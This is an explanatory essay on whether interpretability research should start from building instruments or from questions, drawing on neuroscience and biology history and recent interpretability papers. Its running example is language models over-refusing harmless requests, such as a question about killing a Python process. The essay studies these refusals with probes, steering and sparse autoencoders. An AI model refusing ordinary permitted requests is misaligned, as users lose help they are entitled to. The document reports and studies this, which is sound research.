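# Tools or questions first: what neuroscience and biology suggest about building interpretability instruments

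## What the dispute is about and the terms it uses

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that explains a neural network's behaviour by its internal representations and computations. Researchers in the field disagree about whether a team with funding for one year should build a better instrument or use existing methods to study a particular puzzle about a model's behaviour. An instrument here is a technique, device, dataset or piece of software that lets researchers observe, change or analyse a system and that can serve many studies. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues argue in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that the field needs both better methods and wider use of current ones. That leaves open how much of each it needs and in what order, and the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic changed their priorities in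 2025 and 2026. Biologists and neuroscientists had much the same argument earlier, over sequencing the human genome, mapping the wiring of nervous systems and simulating brains.

### Weights, activations and features

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input. Training sets the weights, and they normally stay the same while the model is in use. Its activations are the numbers the layers compute from a particular input, so they change with every prompt. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta with about eight billion weights, the main activations at each layer form a list of 4,096 numbers for every word or piece of a word. Researchers can read all of these numbers but cannot easily tell from them what the model is computing, because developers design the training procedure, not the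 algorithm it produces.

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the main obstacle to finding meaning in single units, or neurons, is that one neuron may respond strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated to a human reader. Much research therefore looks for features. A feature is a pattern in the network's activity that researchers take to stand for one concept. The simplest kind is a direction, which raises some of the numbers that make up that activity and lowers others, in fixed proportions. For Barez and colleagues, a feature should match its concept, and strengthening or suppressing the feature should also change the behaviour that goes with the concept.

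A probe is a simple classifier that learns to read one piece of information from the activations. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B while it handled five kinds of task, including translation and sentiment analysis. A probe identified the task with 80% accuracy from the first layer's activations, and accuracy reached 99% by the sixth layer. Such a result shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it, a distinction Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. Neuroscientists face the same problem. They can read the category of an object a person is looking at from activity across much of the visual system, but only part of that activity predicts how the person will categorise the object.

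Perturbation means changing, silencing or removing a component to see what effect this has on the system. Steering is one form of it. A researcher averages the activations over prompts that bring out some behaviour, subtracts the average over prompts that do not, and so obtains a direction *r*. Adding a multiple of *r* while the model runs pushes it towards the behaviour:

*x′ = x + αr*

Here *x* is the original activation and *α* sets the strength of the push. Perturbations can mislead too. Hu and colleagues cite work on zebra finches in which briefly silencing a brain region involved in song disrupts singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to the region recover their song. Suddenly silencing the region disrupts regions downstream, so the effect on singing is a poor guide to what the silenced region does.

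A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to represent another network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. One half turns the activations into a list in which nearly every entry is zero, and the other half rebuilds the activations from the nonzero entries. Nobody specifies the concepts in advance, so the features have no names until someone annotates them, which means labeling each one, usually after looking at the texts on which it is active.

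### Kinds of research

Tool-driven research aims first to build a new or better instrument and leaves its uses for later. Question-driven research starts from a particular phenomenon and picks or builds methods to suit it. In *Strong Inference*, the biophysicist John Platt (1964) made nearly the same distinction, between "method-oriented" and "problem-oriented" scientists, and firmly favored the problem-oriented ones. He accepted surveys and equipment design as long as they formed part of a chain of reasoning about how nature works.

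Hypothesis-driven research is narrower than question-driven research because it tests a stated, falsifiable answer to a question. Kell and Oliver (2004), in *Here is the evidence, now what is the hypothesis?*, use the word *hypothesis* only for a specific proposition about how a system behaves that leads to a checkable prediction. The belief that certain data will be valuable does not count, because otherwise every project would be hypothesis-driven.

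Discovery science lists all the elements of a system, such as every gene, without a prior hypothesis about them. The term comes from the biologist Leroy Hood, and Thomas, in *Beyond Serendipity*, gives the sequencing of the human genome as its most prominent example. Oliver had worked this way on yeast chromosome III, the first chromosome ever sequenced. He told audiences beforehand only that he "expected to find the unexpected", and the chromosome turned out to hold about five times as many genes as classical genetics had found.

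Exploratory experimentation lies somewhere between a catalogue and a test. The historian of science Friedrich Steinle uses the term for experiments that systematically vary conditions to find regularities, typically when researchers lack a theory or even a settled set of concepts. A question or an interest guides the work, and theory may help direct it, but the experiments do not test a theory. Colaço, in *Rethinking the Role of Theory in Exploratory Experimentation*, describes neuroscientists who stimulate a brain area with magnetic pulses to see how behaviour changes. They use what they already believe about the area to decide where and how to stimulate it, but they do not set out to test those beliefs.

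These kinds of research overlap, so a single project can fit several of the labels. Elliott (2007), in *Varieties of Exploratory Experimentation in Nanotoxicology*, examined a plan for finding out which nanoparticles harm living tissue. The plan called for varying the particles' size, shape and surface charge and for collecting large amounts of data on gene activity. This work depended on new ways of making and measuring the particles. Elliott counts all of these activities, including the development of instruments, as exploratory experimentation. Feest and Devezer (2025) likewise argue that exploratory and theoretical work need not exclude each other. The dispute in interpretability is about which aim should decide what a team does next when it cannot pursue them all.

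### One question, three first months

Language models sometimes refuse harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a programmer's question about stopping a running program, which a model may refuse because it resembles a question about killing. Over-refusal is a side effect of safety training, since a model that learns to refuse more of the dangerous requests may also refuse more of those that only look dangerous.

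A tool-builder would spend the first month on an instrument for which refusal is one test case among others. That might mean training an SAE for a model that lacks one, then measuring how faithfully it rebuilds the activations, how few features it needs, and whether steering with those features beats steering in random directions. The month would probably produce no answer about refusal, but it might produce a tool that other people need. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), for example, studied three models in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* but had to leave Qwen out of the SAE part of their work because they found no public SAE for the version they used.

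A question-first researcher would begin by collecting harmless requests that the model refuses and similar ones that it answers. This requires a definition of refusal. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), human raters counted a response as a refusal even if it looked helpful but withheld the core of what the user had asked for. The researcher would then propose rival explanations. The model may have one internal signal for refusing that alarming words set off by mistake, or mistaken refusals may arise separately within each kind of task.

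Maskey and colleagues tested roughly this pair of ideas with existing methods. They computed one direction for mistaken refusals and another for correct refusals of harmful requests, and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.41 at the seventeenth layer. Activations for mistakenly refused requests lay close to those for answered requests of the same task, and far from those for correct refusals. Steering adapted to each task also removed the mistaken refusals, and it disturbed the correct ones less than steering with a single shared direction did. These results favour the second explanation for this one model. The researchers caution that one of their probes separated mistaken from correct refusals perfectly from the first layer on, probably because the two sets of prompts came from different datasets and differed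 in wording. The same difference could have widened the gap between the two directions.

A cataloguer would not single out refusal at all. The first month would go into running an SAE over a large and varied body of text, listing the features and starting to label them, in the expectation that features for refusal would turn up among thousands of others. Joad and colleagues did something like this on a small scale, for refusal only. They took 11 groups of prompts, ranging from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer, and gave each feature *j* a score:

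*Δⱼ = fⱼ(refused) − fⱼ(answered)*

Here *f* is the share of prompts on which the feature is active. The first *f* is measured on prompts that the model rightly refused, and the second on harmless prompts that it answered. A feature active on 90% of the refused prompts and 10% of the answered ones would score 0.8. Joad and colleagues kept the ten highest-scoring features for each group. Many of these features appeared in more than one group, and the researchers labelled the most widely shared. Others were specific to particular subjects or styles of refusal.

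Their study began from a question, depended on instruments that other people had built, and produced a short annotated catalogue, so it belongs to all three camps. It also complicates the answer that Maskey and colleagues reached. The 11 groups had clearly different directions, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Yet steering along any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together, in nearly the same proportion, rather than giving the 11 separate controls that a researcher who only compared directions would have expected. The choice of direction mostly changed how the model refused, such as by citing a policy or asking for missing context.

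### What an argument from precedent needs

Anyone who argues that a complete catalogue of a network's features would prove worthwhile because the genome project did is arguing by analogy. In such an argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes it, two cases are alike in known respects and one has a further property, so the other plausibly has it too. These arguments vary enormously in strength. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid thought it not unreasonable to suppose that other planets were inhabited, because they orbit the sun and turn on their axes as the Earth does, and several have moons. The philosopher Mary Hesse called resemblances between two cases horizontal relations, and the causal and other ties within each case vertical relations. Reid had found real horizontal relations, but he had few vertical ones to connect those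 resemblances with life.

The genome argument has a horizontal relation, since both catalogues list the parts of a complicated system before anyone knows what most of them do. The vertical relation is harder to establish because it requires explaining why the genome sequence was useful. It was surely useful in part because two laboratories that sequence the same DNA get very nearly the same result. This part of the precedent only partly carries over to SAEs. Hu and colleagues report that individual features can differ between independently trained SAEs, although the broader subspaces that the features occupy are reproducible.

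Hu and colleagues also give a reason to treat neuroscience as a precedent. Neuroscientists first tried to explain perception by single selective neurons, then turned to the joint activity of many cells, and research on image-recognition networks later made the same shift. That makes neuroscience a good guide to mistakes of inference, but a less certain one to what research costs or how long it takes because, as Sharkey and colleagues point out, researchers can access and control artificial networks to a degree that living systems do not allow.

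Historians also face a problem in choosing cases. Pitt (2001), in *The Dilemma of Case Studies*, argues that picking a case because it fits a thesis does not test the thesis, and that historians who start from the case instead cannot reasonably generalise from one example, or even two or three. Scholl and Räz, in *Towards a Methodology for Integrated History and Philosophy of Science*, answer that historians should state their criteria for choosing cases, so that others can check them for bias, and should use the cases to refine a claim gradually instead of proving or refuting it outright.

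The bias is easy to fall into with scientific instruments. Kell and Oliver name DNA sequencing and the polymerase chain reaction, a method for copying DNA, as technologies that won Nobel prizes without any hypothesis behind them. A list of prizewinners omits every instrument that nobody adopted, so it cannot show how often building instruments succeeds. Large public programmes are better evidence of this, because their promises stay on record whether or not they come true. But there are few of them, and they may be a poor guide to how a small tool from a single laboratory will fare. Counts over many projects or papers help with these problems, and McAllister (2018) argues in *Using History as Evidence in Philosophy of Science* that some general claims about science require quantitative methods more than case studies.

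### Where the positions part

The dispute has five main points. The first is whether useful instruments can be planned. Those who would build instruments first suppose that a team can know today what an instrument must do and roughly how to build it, but their critics doubt this. The second is whether a complete map would explain the system, or at least make explanation much faster, as cataloguers expect. A full list of the features active when a model turns down the Python question might still leave open why it did so. The third is how many feature labels would remain usable once refusal is defined, since a team could label thousands of features before anyone has settled whether evasive advice counts. The fourth is whether good tools have come mainly from people who set out to build tools or from people who needed one to answer a question. The fifth is how far the historical evidence applies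 to interpretability, which depends on whether brains and genomes are a fair comparison for a system whose every weight and activation researchers can read, copy and change.

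## The case for building instruments first

The case for building instruments first rests on three claims. Researchers can discover only what they can observe or change, so progress often depends on a better instrument. A new instrument also reveals things that nobody had thought to ask about, and researchers who start from a question are unlikely to look for them. Finally, many teams can use an instrument that one team has to pay for, so teams that each pursue their own question will build too few. If these claims are right, a field with immature methods should pay some people to build instruments before anyone knows what most of the uses will be.

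### When progress waits for an instrument

A much-quoted slogan for this view, from the molecular biologist Sydney Brenner, is that science needs "new techniques, new discoveries and new ideas, probably in that order" to advance. In *Life sentences*, Brenner (2002) traced the slogan to a talk he gave in Basel on 20 March 1980. His notes show that he spoke of the "interplay of techniques, discoveries and new ideas" and added "probably in that order of decreasing importance". Miranda Robertson, who reported on the meeting in *Nature* that June, left out the word "interplay".

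Brenner's original claim is weaker than the slogan. He was looking back over one decade of biology, and he put techniques first among things that work together. He also saw a drawback in biologists being able to answer many questions simply by extracting the facts. In the same talk, he warned that young researchers felt resources and logistics counted for more than ingenuity in some areas. In another remark, reproduced in *In the Words of Sydney Brenner* (2008), he complained of an "orgy of fact extraction" that had built up a debt of theory.

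The philosopher John Bickle (2016) goes much further. In *Revolutions in Neuroscience*, he argues that the field's revolutions over the previous 60 years depended exclusively on new experimental tools. He lists four: electrodes fine enough to record from single neurons, gene targeting in mammals, brain imaging, and optogenetics, which controls chosen neurons with light.

Gene targeting is his most detailed case, and it supports the first premise well. By the late 1980s many neuroscientists suspected that learning depends on long-term potentiation (LTP), a lasting increase in the strength of a connection between neurons. Richard Morris had given rats a drug that blocks LTP. The rats had trouble finding a platform hidden under cloudy water, a task that requires the hippocampus, but could still find one marked by a visible cue. But the drug might have disturbed the hippocampus in some other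 way, and neuroscientists did not expect more experiments with such drugs to rule that out.

Alcino Silva and colleagues got around the problem in 1992 by removing a single gene from mice. The gene codes for a protein that neurons were thought to need for LTP. Signalling between the neurons remained normal, but most of the neurons tested no longer showed LTP. The mice never learned to find the hidden platform as quickly as normal mice, although they caught up when the platform was marked. The new tool separated two explanations that the drug could not. It could not show on which side of a connection LTP arises, because the mice lacked the protein on both sides.

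This case supports tool-driven research less than Bickle's thesis suggests. He says that each revolutionary tool has a "motivating problem", a specific experimental need that existing tools cannot meet. Silva's group wanted to know whether LTP underlies memory and adapted a technique that Mario Capecchi had developed to study genes in mouse development. The experiment had to wait for an instrument, but the researchers knew which instrument they needed and what to do with it because they had a question. Even so, Bickle later wrote in *Putting Theory in its Place* that theory in laboratory sciences is secondary to new research tools and entirely dependent on them.

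The neuroscientist David Parker disputes this in *Kuhnian revolutions in neuroscience* (2018), which collects cases where researchers' beliefs held them back. In the nineteenth century, Johannes Müller thought nerve signals travelled too fast to measure. Hermann von Helmholtz measured their speed with new equipment, but he blamed the delay in measuring it on the assumption that it was infinite rather than on a lack of technique.

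Parker's best case is more recent. In the 1960s Joseph Altman used a radioactive label that dividing cells take up, and found new neurons in the brains of adult rats and cats. The claim that adult mammals don't grow new neurons stayed in textbooks for decades. Most neuroscientists accepted Altman's finding only after the 1990s, when several groups repeated it with markers that were easier to use and better at distinguishing neurons from other brain cells. Better tools clearly helped, since critics had doubted that the new cells were neurons. But Altman had anticipated that doubt and cut very thin tissue sections to address it, and Michael Kaplan later confirmed the result with an electron microscope. The first premise is therefore true of some fields at some times. A team that relies on it has to show that its field is held back by a lack of observations rather than by researchers' reluctance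 to accept existing ones.

### Things nobody had asked about

In *Imagined Worlds* (1997), the physicist Freeman Dyson argued that new tools have started more scientific revolutions than new concepts have. He objected to the influence of Thomas Kuhn, whose *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) describes a revolution as the replacement of one set of concepts by another that is incompatible with it. Dyson counted seven major conceptual revolutions in 500 years, including those of Copernicus, Darwin and Einstein, and about twenty that began with tools, such as the telescope and the use of X-ray diffraction to find the structure of large biological molecules. In his view, a new concept explains old things in new ways, while a new tool reveals new things that then need explaining.

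Dyson returned to the subject in a 2012 essay for *Science*, *Is science mostly driven by ideas or by tools?* According to the chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar, writing in Scientific American's *Chemistry and Biology*, the essay argues that tools drive revolutions at least as much as ideas do. Jogalekar himself expects this to vary between sciences, because the more complicated a system is, the less theory can predict about it and the more researchers have to measure. Chemists have determined the structures of millions of molecules with X-ray diffraction and magnetic resonance, yet they find it far harder to predict how a simple molecule will crystallise than to crystallise it by trial and error. If Jogalekar is right, instruments should matter most for studying systems such as brains and large neural networks.

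The telescope fits Dyson's description. When Galileo pointed one at Jupiter in 1610, he found four moons that nobody had been looking for. Gene targeting fits it less well. Parker compares two reviews of LTP research by the same authors, one from 1993 and one from 2013, and finds that they discuss many of the same issues in the same language. He thinks a scientist who left the field before 1990 would have no difficulty following it today. He makes a similar point about optogenetics, quoting Edward Boyden, one of its developers, who wrote in 2015 that it had caused no major paradigm shift.

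Parker is using Kuhn's standard, under which only a change of concepts counts as a revolution. A tool can lead to many discoveries without meeting that standard, so his objection weakens Bickle's talk of revolutions more than it weakens the second premise. But it does suggest a distinction between instruments that reveal parts of the world people had never seen, as the telescope did, and instruments that give researchers finer control over parts they already had theories about, as gene targeting did. The second kind may be just as valuable, but mostly for answering questions that people are already asking. In a passage quoted in *Kuhn and Galison* (2019), Dyson says that the tool-driven and concept-driven pictures are both true and that neither is complete.

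### One instrument, many users

Dyson took his view of tool-driven science from the historian Peter Galison, whose *Image and Logic* (1997) tells the history of particle physics through its detectors. According to a review in Harvard Magazine, Galison follows two traditions. Builders in the "image" tradition made devices such as the cloud chamber, which produced pictures of particle collisions. Those in the "logic" tradition made devices such as the Geiger counter, which registers that a particle has passed without showing what it did. In *What can particle physicists count on?*, Galison outlines the book and traces the equipment to unlikely places, including weather stations and the armour plating of scrapped warships.

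Galison (1988) also rejects replacing a theory-first history with technological determinism. *History, Philosophy, and the Central Metaphor* compares physics to a brick wall in which theory, experiment and instruments form separate layers. A break in one layer need not line up with a break in another, so physicists may keep their detectors when the theory changes, or change detectors while the theory stays the same. His history still supports the idea that instrument-building is a craft with its own journals, skills and exchange of parts, and that one instrument can link experiments that otherwise have little in common.

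This is where the economic argument comes in. A published method is close to what economists call a public good, because one laboratory's use of it leaves no less for the others. Suppose an instrument costs *c* to build and is worth *b* to each of *n* teams. Building it is worthwhile for the field if *nb* is greater than *c*, but worthwhile for a single team only if *b* is. Nobody acting alone will build it when

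*b < c < nb*

An instrument can be worth building for the field but not for any single team. If one takes a year to make and saves each of 30 teams a month, the field gains 30 months for 12, but a team that built it only for its own use would lose 11. A refusal study by Joad and colleagues may be a small example. They left Qwen out of part of the study because they had no SAE for it, and training one for a single comparison might have taken more work than the comparison was worth to them.

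Gene targeting shows that a tool can have many users. Five months after Silva's results appeared, Eric Kandel's laboratory reported knocking out four related genes in separate lines of mice and found that only one mattered for LTP and spatial learning. Bickle says that every serious research institution now has a facility for making such animals. But the same history counts against the claim that no single project will find a tool worth building. Silva's and Kandel's groups both did the difficult work of adapting the technique because the answer about memory was worth the effort to them. The gap between a tool's value to the field and the incentive for any one project to build it is probably widest for dull, general-purpose tools that make many studies slightly easier but don't lead to a major result in any of them.

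Builders also have to persuade people to use their tools. Bickle calls the early, striking results that convince specialists to adopt a tool "hook experiments". In his main case, these depended on equipment that already existed, including Morris's water maze and methods for recording from brain slices. The value of *n* is therefore a guess when the work begins, and a team that overestimates it will build a tool for users who never adopt it.

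To improve the guess, Boyden and his colleague Adam Marblestone (2019) advise inventors in *Architecting Discovery* to collect specific hypotheses that different groups want to test and look for a capability that all the groups lack. The inventors then work backwards from that capability to possible designs. They can split the set of conceivable solutions in two, then keep splitting each part until the branches end in projects small enough to try. They can also imagine the opposite of what everyone else is doing. Most microscopists were trying to zoom in further on tissue, so Boyden's group asked what would happen if they enlarged the tissue instead. This led to expansion microscopy, in which researchers swell a specimen evenly before they look at it.

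This kind of tool-building also begins with questions, but with a whole family of them at once. Boyden and Marblestone acknowledge that a programme may spend heavily on scaling up technology for the wrong level, because neuroscientists do not agree on whether they need to map molecules, synapses or types of cell before they can explain what a brain does. They compare some projects in neuroscience to attempting a moon landing in 1600, when no amount of money would have made up for the missing mechanics and calculus. They are somewhat encouraged by work on a small cluster of neurons that controls a crab's stomach. Researchers can record every cell in it, map the connections and profile the molecules, and together these methods have taught them a good deal about how circuits work. Interpretability researchers face the same choice of level when they decide whether to build instruments for neurons,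 features or weights.

### The microscope comparison

Interpretability researchers made a version of this argument in 2020, when Chris Olah, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and his colleagues published the online essay *Zoom In*. They observed that new sciences have often begun when an instrument let people see in finer detail, as cell biology did after the microscope. Their central proposal, quoted in The Transmitter's *Trading places*, was to treat single neurons and even single weights as worth serious study, and to spend thousands of hours tracing their connections.

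Olah and colleagues studied a network that classifies images and found units that respond to curves at particular angles. Based on such examples, they made three speculative claims: features are the basic units of neural networks, weights connect features into circuits that carry out computations, and similar features and circuits recur in different networks. They compared these to three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. The comparison was thus partly an argument for stating bold claims early and correcting them through closer observation.

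The microscope is a less encouraging example because theory followed it slowly. Robert Hooke described cells in 1665, 174 years before Schwann published his cell theory. Seeing finer detail also did not settle what the nervous system was made of. Parker recounts that anatomists in the late nineteenth century disagreed about whether it consists of separate cells or one continuous net. Camillo Golgi, who had invented a stain that made nerve cells visible, believed in the net, but Santiago Ramón y Cajal used an improved version of the same stain to argue for separate cells. Parker credits Cajal's success mainly to his decision to study young and simple nervous systems, where the branches were easier to follow.

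The first claim in *Zoom In* is also about what the basic units are, and seeing a network more clearly may not be enough to settle it. Hooke's contemporaries could not see cells without a lens, but interpretability researchers can already read every number in a network. They need help making sense of those numbers, so their instruments have to provide some of the interpretation that biologists left to theory.

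### The instruments nobody remembers

These histories, like lists of prizewinning technologies, leave out the tools that failed. Bickle starts with the developments that changed neuroscience and finds a tool behind each one. Dyson's tally has the same limitation. It suggests that more revolutions have started with tools than with concepts, but a funder needs to know how likely a new tool is to start a revolution.

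Tools can account for most scientific revolutions even if an attempt to build a new instrument is less likely to produce one than an attempt at a new theory. If Dyson's twenty tool-driven revolutions had come from 2,000 serious attempts at instruments, and his seven concept-driven ones from 350 serious attempts at theories, the success rates would be one in 100 for instruments and one in 50 for theories. These numbers of attempts are invented, and Dyson's count does not include the real ones.

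A defender of instruments can reply that low odds do not matter if the successes are large enough. If an attempt costs *c*, succeeds with probability *p* and is worth *V* when it does, it pays on average as long as

*pV > c*

If an attempt has one chance in 100 of succeeding, a success has to be worth more than 100 times the cost of the attempt. The telescope and gene targeting surely were. But these examples show how large the value of a success, *V*, can be and provide almost no evidence about its probability, *p*, so a laboratory cannot use them to decide how much of its budget to put into instruments.

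Boyden and Marblestone focus on *c*. They accept that inventing a tool takes luck, since the inventor may have to stumble on the right molecule, but they think getting lucky could take less time and money than it does in drug development. Clinical development of a brain drug takes about a decade and perhaps a billion dollars, and 90% of the candidates that reach human trials still fail. They give no failure rate for tools, but a team that can find out within a few months that its instrument doesn't work can accept a much lower chance of success than a drug company can.

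## The case for starting from a question

Researchers who want to start from a question accept that science needs instruments. They argue that instruments yield far more observations than anyone can use, and that people can pick out the important ones only if they already have some account of what the system does. The best-known version of this argument in neuroscience is *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), by Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues. They single out Bickle's article on tool-driven revolutions, which they read as making molecular biology the model for understanding the brain. Most psychologists probably found their message obvious, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *If Neuroscience Needs Behavior, What Does Behavioral Science Need?*, but neuroscientists began arguing about it at once.

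### Feathers and flight

Krakauer and colleagues build on David Marr, whose book *Vision* (1982) distinguished three levels for explaining an information-processing system. *Artifacts and levels of abstraction* (2022) recounts Marr's own example of a cash register. The computational level covers what the machine does (add up prices) and why (the shop needs a total). The algorithmic level covers how it represents the numbers, such as in Arabic or Roman numerals, and the steps by which it adds them. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. Knowing one level is not enough to determine the next, because different algorithms can produce the same total and one algorithm can run on very different materials.

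Marr thought it much harder to work out an algorithm from the hardware than from the problem the system has to solve. He compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying a bird's flight through feathers alone. Krakauer and colleagues point out that an ostrich feather would hardly suggest to anyone that flight exists. Someone who already knows that birds fly by flapping their wings can ask what the feathers contribute.

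They conclude that neuroscientists should usually start by using behavioural experiments alone to break a behaviour into its component processes, and then look for the circuits responsible. Perturbing a circuit can show that it causes a behaviour, but a researcher who knows exactly which neurons to silence to stop an animal reaching for food may still be unable to write the rules that would make a robot reach.

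One of their examples is how barn owls locate sounds in the dark. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed a way for a brain to turn this difference into a position. Signals from the two ears travel along lines that delay them by various amounts, and they meet at a row of detectors, each of which responds only when both signals arrive together. If the sound reaches the left ear at time *t₁* and the right ear at *t₂*, and the lines to a particular detector add delays of *d₁* and *d₂*, that detector responds when

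*t₁ + d₁ = t₂ + d₂*

A sound that reaches the left ear 100 microseconds early therefore activates the detector whose left-hand line is 100 microseconds slower than its right-hand one. The active detector indicates where the sound came from. Jeffress's model prompted decades of anatomical and physiological work, which largely confirmed it in barn owls. Krakauer and colleagues find it hard to imagine that recording and staining alone would have led to the same explanation.

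The second half of the example supports their case less. Gerbils solve the same problem with a different algorithm. Analysing the problem could suggest candidate algorithms, but researchers had to look inside the brain to find out which one a given animal uses.

Krakauer and colleagues also accuse technique-led neuroscience of what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called substitution, which is answering an easier question in place of a hard one without noticing. The hard question is how a brain produces a behaviour, and the easier one is which neurons affect the behaviour when researchers manipulate them. Verbs such as "underlies" and "mediates" then make the answer to the easier question sound like an answer to the hard one.

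Their discussion of mirror neurons shows how this can happen. These cells, first found in the premotor cortex of monkeys, fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another individual perform it. Some researchers inferred that the cells let the monkey understand the other's action, but the experiments did not separately test whether the monkey understood it. An interpretability researcher would make a similar mistake by labelling a feature "recognises danger" because it is active on harmful requests, without checking whether it is also active on a programmer's question about killing a Python process.

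Krakauer and colleagues still want new tools, and claim only that behavioural work should come first "for the most part" when the aim is to explain behaviour. Bickle's main case fits that order quite well. Silva's group could interpret the results from its genetically altered mice because Morris had already devised a task that separated remembering a place from swimming to a visible target.

### The biologists and the radio

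Krakauer and colleagues worry about losing sight of behaviour. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), Yuri Lazebnik worried instead that biologists could list every part of a system and still be unable to repair it. He studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves, at a time when researchers were publishing about 10,000 papers on it a year and seemed to understand it less and less. A mathematics teacher had once advised him to test an approach on a problem with a known solution, so he chose a broken transistor radio. It had about a hundred components, roughly the number of molecules in a fairly complex cell signalling pathway.

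Lazebnik's imaginary biologists get a large supply of identical working radios, open them and sort the parts by shape and colour. Then they remove parts one at a time, or shoot the radios with metal particles, and see which radios stop playing. A lucky researcher finds a wire whose loss silences the radio and names it the Serendipitously Recovered Component. The wire leads to a long extendable object, which becomes the Most Important Component. Another laboratory finds a graphite object that also seems essential and names it the Really Important Component. The two camps argue until someone discovers a switch that determines which of the two objects the radio needs to work.

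The biologists end up with a complete catalogue of a radio's parts, their connections and what happens when each part is removed. The catalogue sometimes lets them fix a radio, for instance when one component is visibly burnt. It does not help when several adjustable components are out of tune, because a badly tuned part looks the same and has the same connections as a well-tuned one.

This is weak evidence, since Lazebnik decided how his biologists would behave and what they would find. His argument also fits awkwardly with putting questions first. The remedy he proposed, a standard, quantitative language like the one engineers use in circuit diagrams, is itself a kind of tool, and he quotes with gratitude a colleague's advice to "learn how to make good tools". Engineers also need more than their training. Lazebnik admits in a caption that the radio is still broken partly because he lost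 its circuit diagram.

### A chip with a known answer

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) turned this kind of thought experiment into a real experiment. They thought a radio was much too simple to stand in for a nervous system, so they chose the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Engineers on a project called Visual6502 had already dissolved the casing of several chips, photographed the silicon and mapped 3,510 transistors. They inferred another 1,018 that the photographs did not capture. From the resulting wiring diagram, they built a simulation accurate enough to run the original Atari games.

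Jonas and Kording treated the transistors as neurons and counted a "spike" whenever a transistor switched on. They used three games as behaviours, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and simulated ten seconds of each game starting up, with nobody playing.

Students of computer science learn how such a chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers held in two small stores called registers. An arithmetic unit does the adding, using adders made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether standard analyses would lead them towards this description.

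They began with the wiring diagram, using an algorithm to sort the transistors of one region into several types. They then disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each game could still draw its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any one of 1,565 others stopped none. Another 200 were necessary for two games and 186 for only one. (The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.) The transistors carry out simple functions such as addition, and a different game might well depend on a different set. But a neuroscientist who found neurons like those 186 might conclude that some of them were specialised for *Donkey Kong*.

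A tuning curve shows how strongly a cell responds to different values of a stimulus, and neuroscientists often use it to infer what the cell does. Jonas and Kording plotted the activity of each transistor against the brightness of the last pixel displayed. A few transistors were strongly tuned to particular brightness levels, but the five they show have no direct role in setting a pixel's brightness. Their tuning probably reflected differences between stages of the game.

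Correlations were no more informative. Most pairs in a sample of 64 transistors were only weakly correlated, yet a model that treated all 64 as independent failed badly at predicting how many would switch on together. Populations of neurons show the same pattern, which neuroscientists often hope will reveal how neurons interact. But a chip with very simple interactions produces it too, so the pattern can't identify the kind of system that produced it.

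Jonas and Kording also averaged activity over regions of the chip, much as some brain recordings do, and found rhythms that resembled those in brains but were by-products of the computation. They then applied Granger causality, which tests whether adding one signal's past improves predictions made from another signal's own past. The method correctly showed that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, and that the instruction decoder influences the chip's status bits. But it also indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

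For the last analysis they used all 3,510 transistors at once. Dimensionality reduction summarises many signals by a few, and the version they chose, non-negative matrix factorisation, starts from a table *X* of every transistor's activity over time. It looks for two smaller tables, with no negative entries, whose product comes close to *X*:

*X ≈ WH*

Here *H* contains the time courses of a few components, and *W* gives each transistor's share in each component. Jonas and Kording used six components and compared them with 25 known signals in the chip. Two components followed the two phases of the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory.

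This was a real discovery about the chip, but a processor's clock shows when it takes each step, not what the step accomplishes. The other analyses were similarly limited. They produced lists, maps and correlations, but the chip is designed as a hierarchy, in which a transistor's contribution depends on the gate and module it belongs to. None of the methods tested for that hierarchy. The data were also narrow, because starting three games uses only some of the chip's abilities.

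### Poor theory or poor instruments?

Krakauer and colleagues took the study as support for their position. They argued that even a complete recording of someone playing a whole game, analysed with better algorithms, would have yielded no meaningful insight into the design, because nobody was testing a hypothesis about behaviour. An engineer who wanted to copy the machine would first study the shapes on the screen, the score and the responses to the joystick, and only then ask how the chip produces them.

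Jonas and Kording did not try this, so their study does not compare starting from behaviour with starting from the chip. The approach also might not have worked here. *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?*, a 2017 post on the blog SelfAwarePatterns, objected that the 6502 is a general-purpose machine, and that researchers should test damaged versions on general computing functions instead of games. The rules of *Donkey Kong* are in the game's program, and the same chip could run a spreadsheet. Analysing the game would therefore reveal a lot about the program but little about the chip's registers and adders.

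A different theory would have helped Jonas and Kording, who say they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them. But they also wanted better instruments: cleaner experiments, such as disabling transistors while controlling exactly which code the chip was running, and analysis methods that look for hierarchy or combine data from several processors. They had studied the chip only while it ran games, partly because biologists cannot yet make an animal perform one isolated computation.

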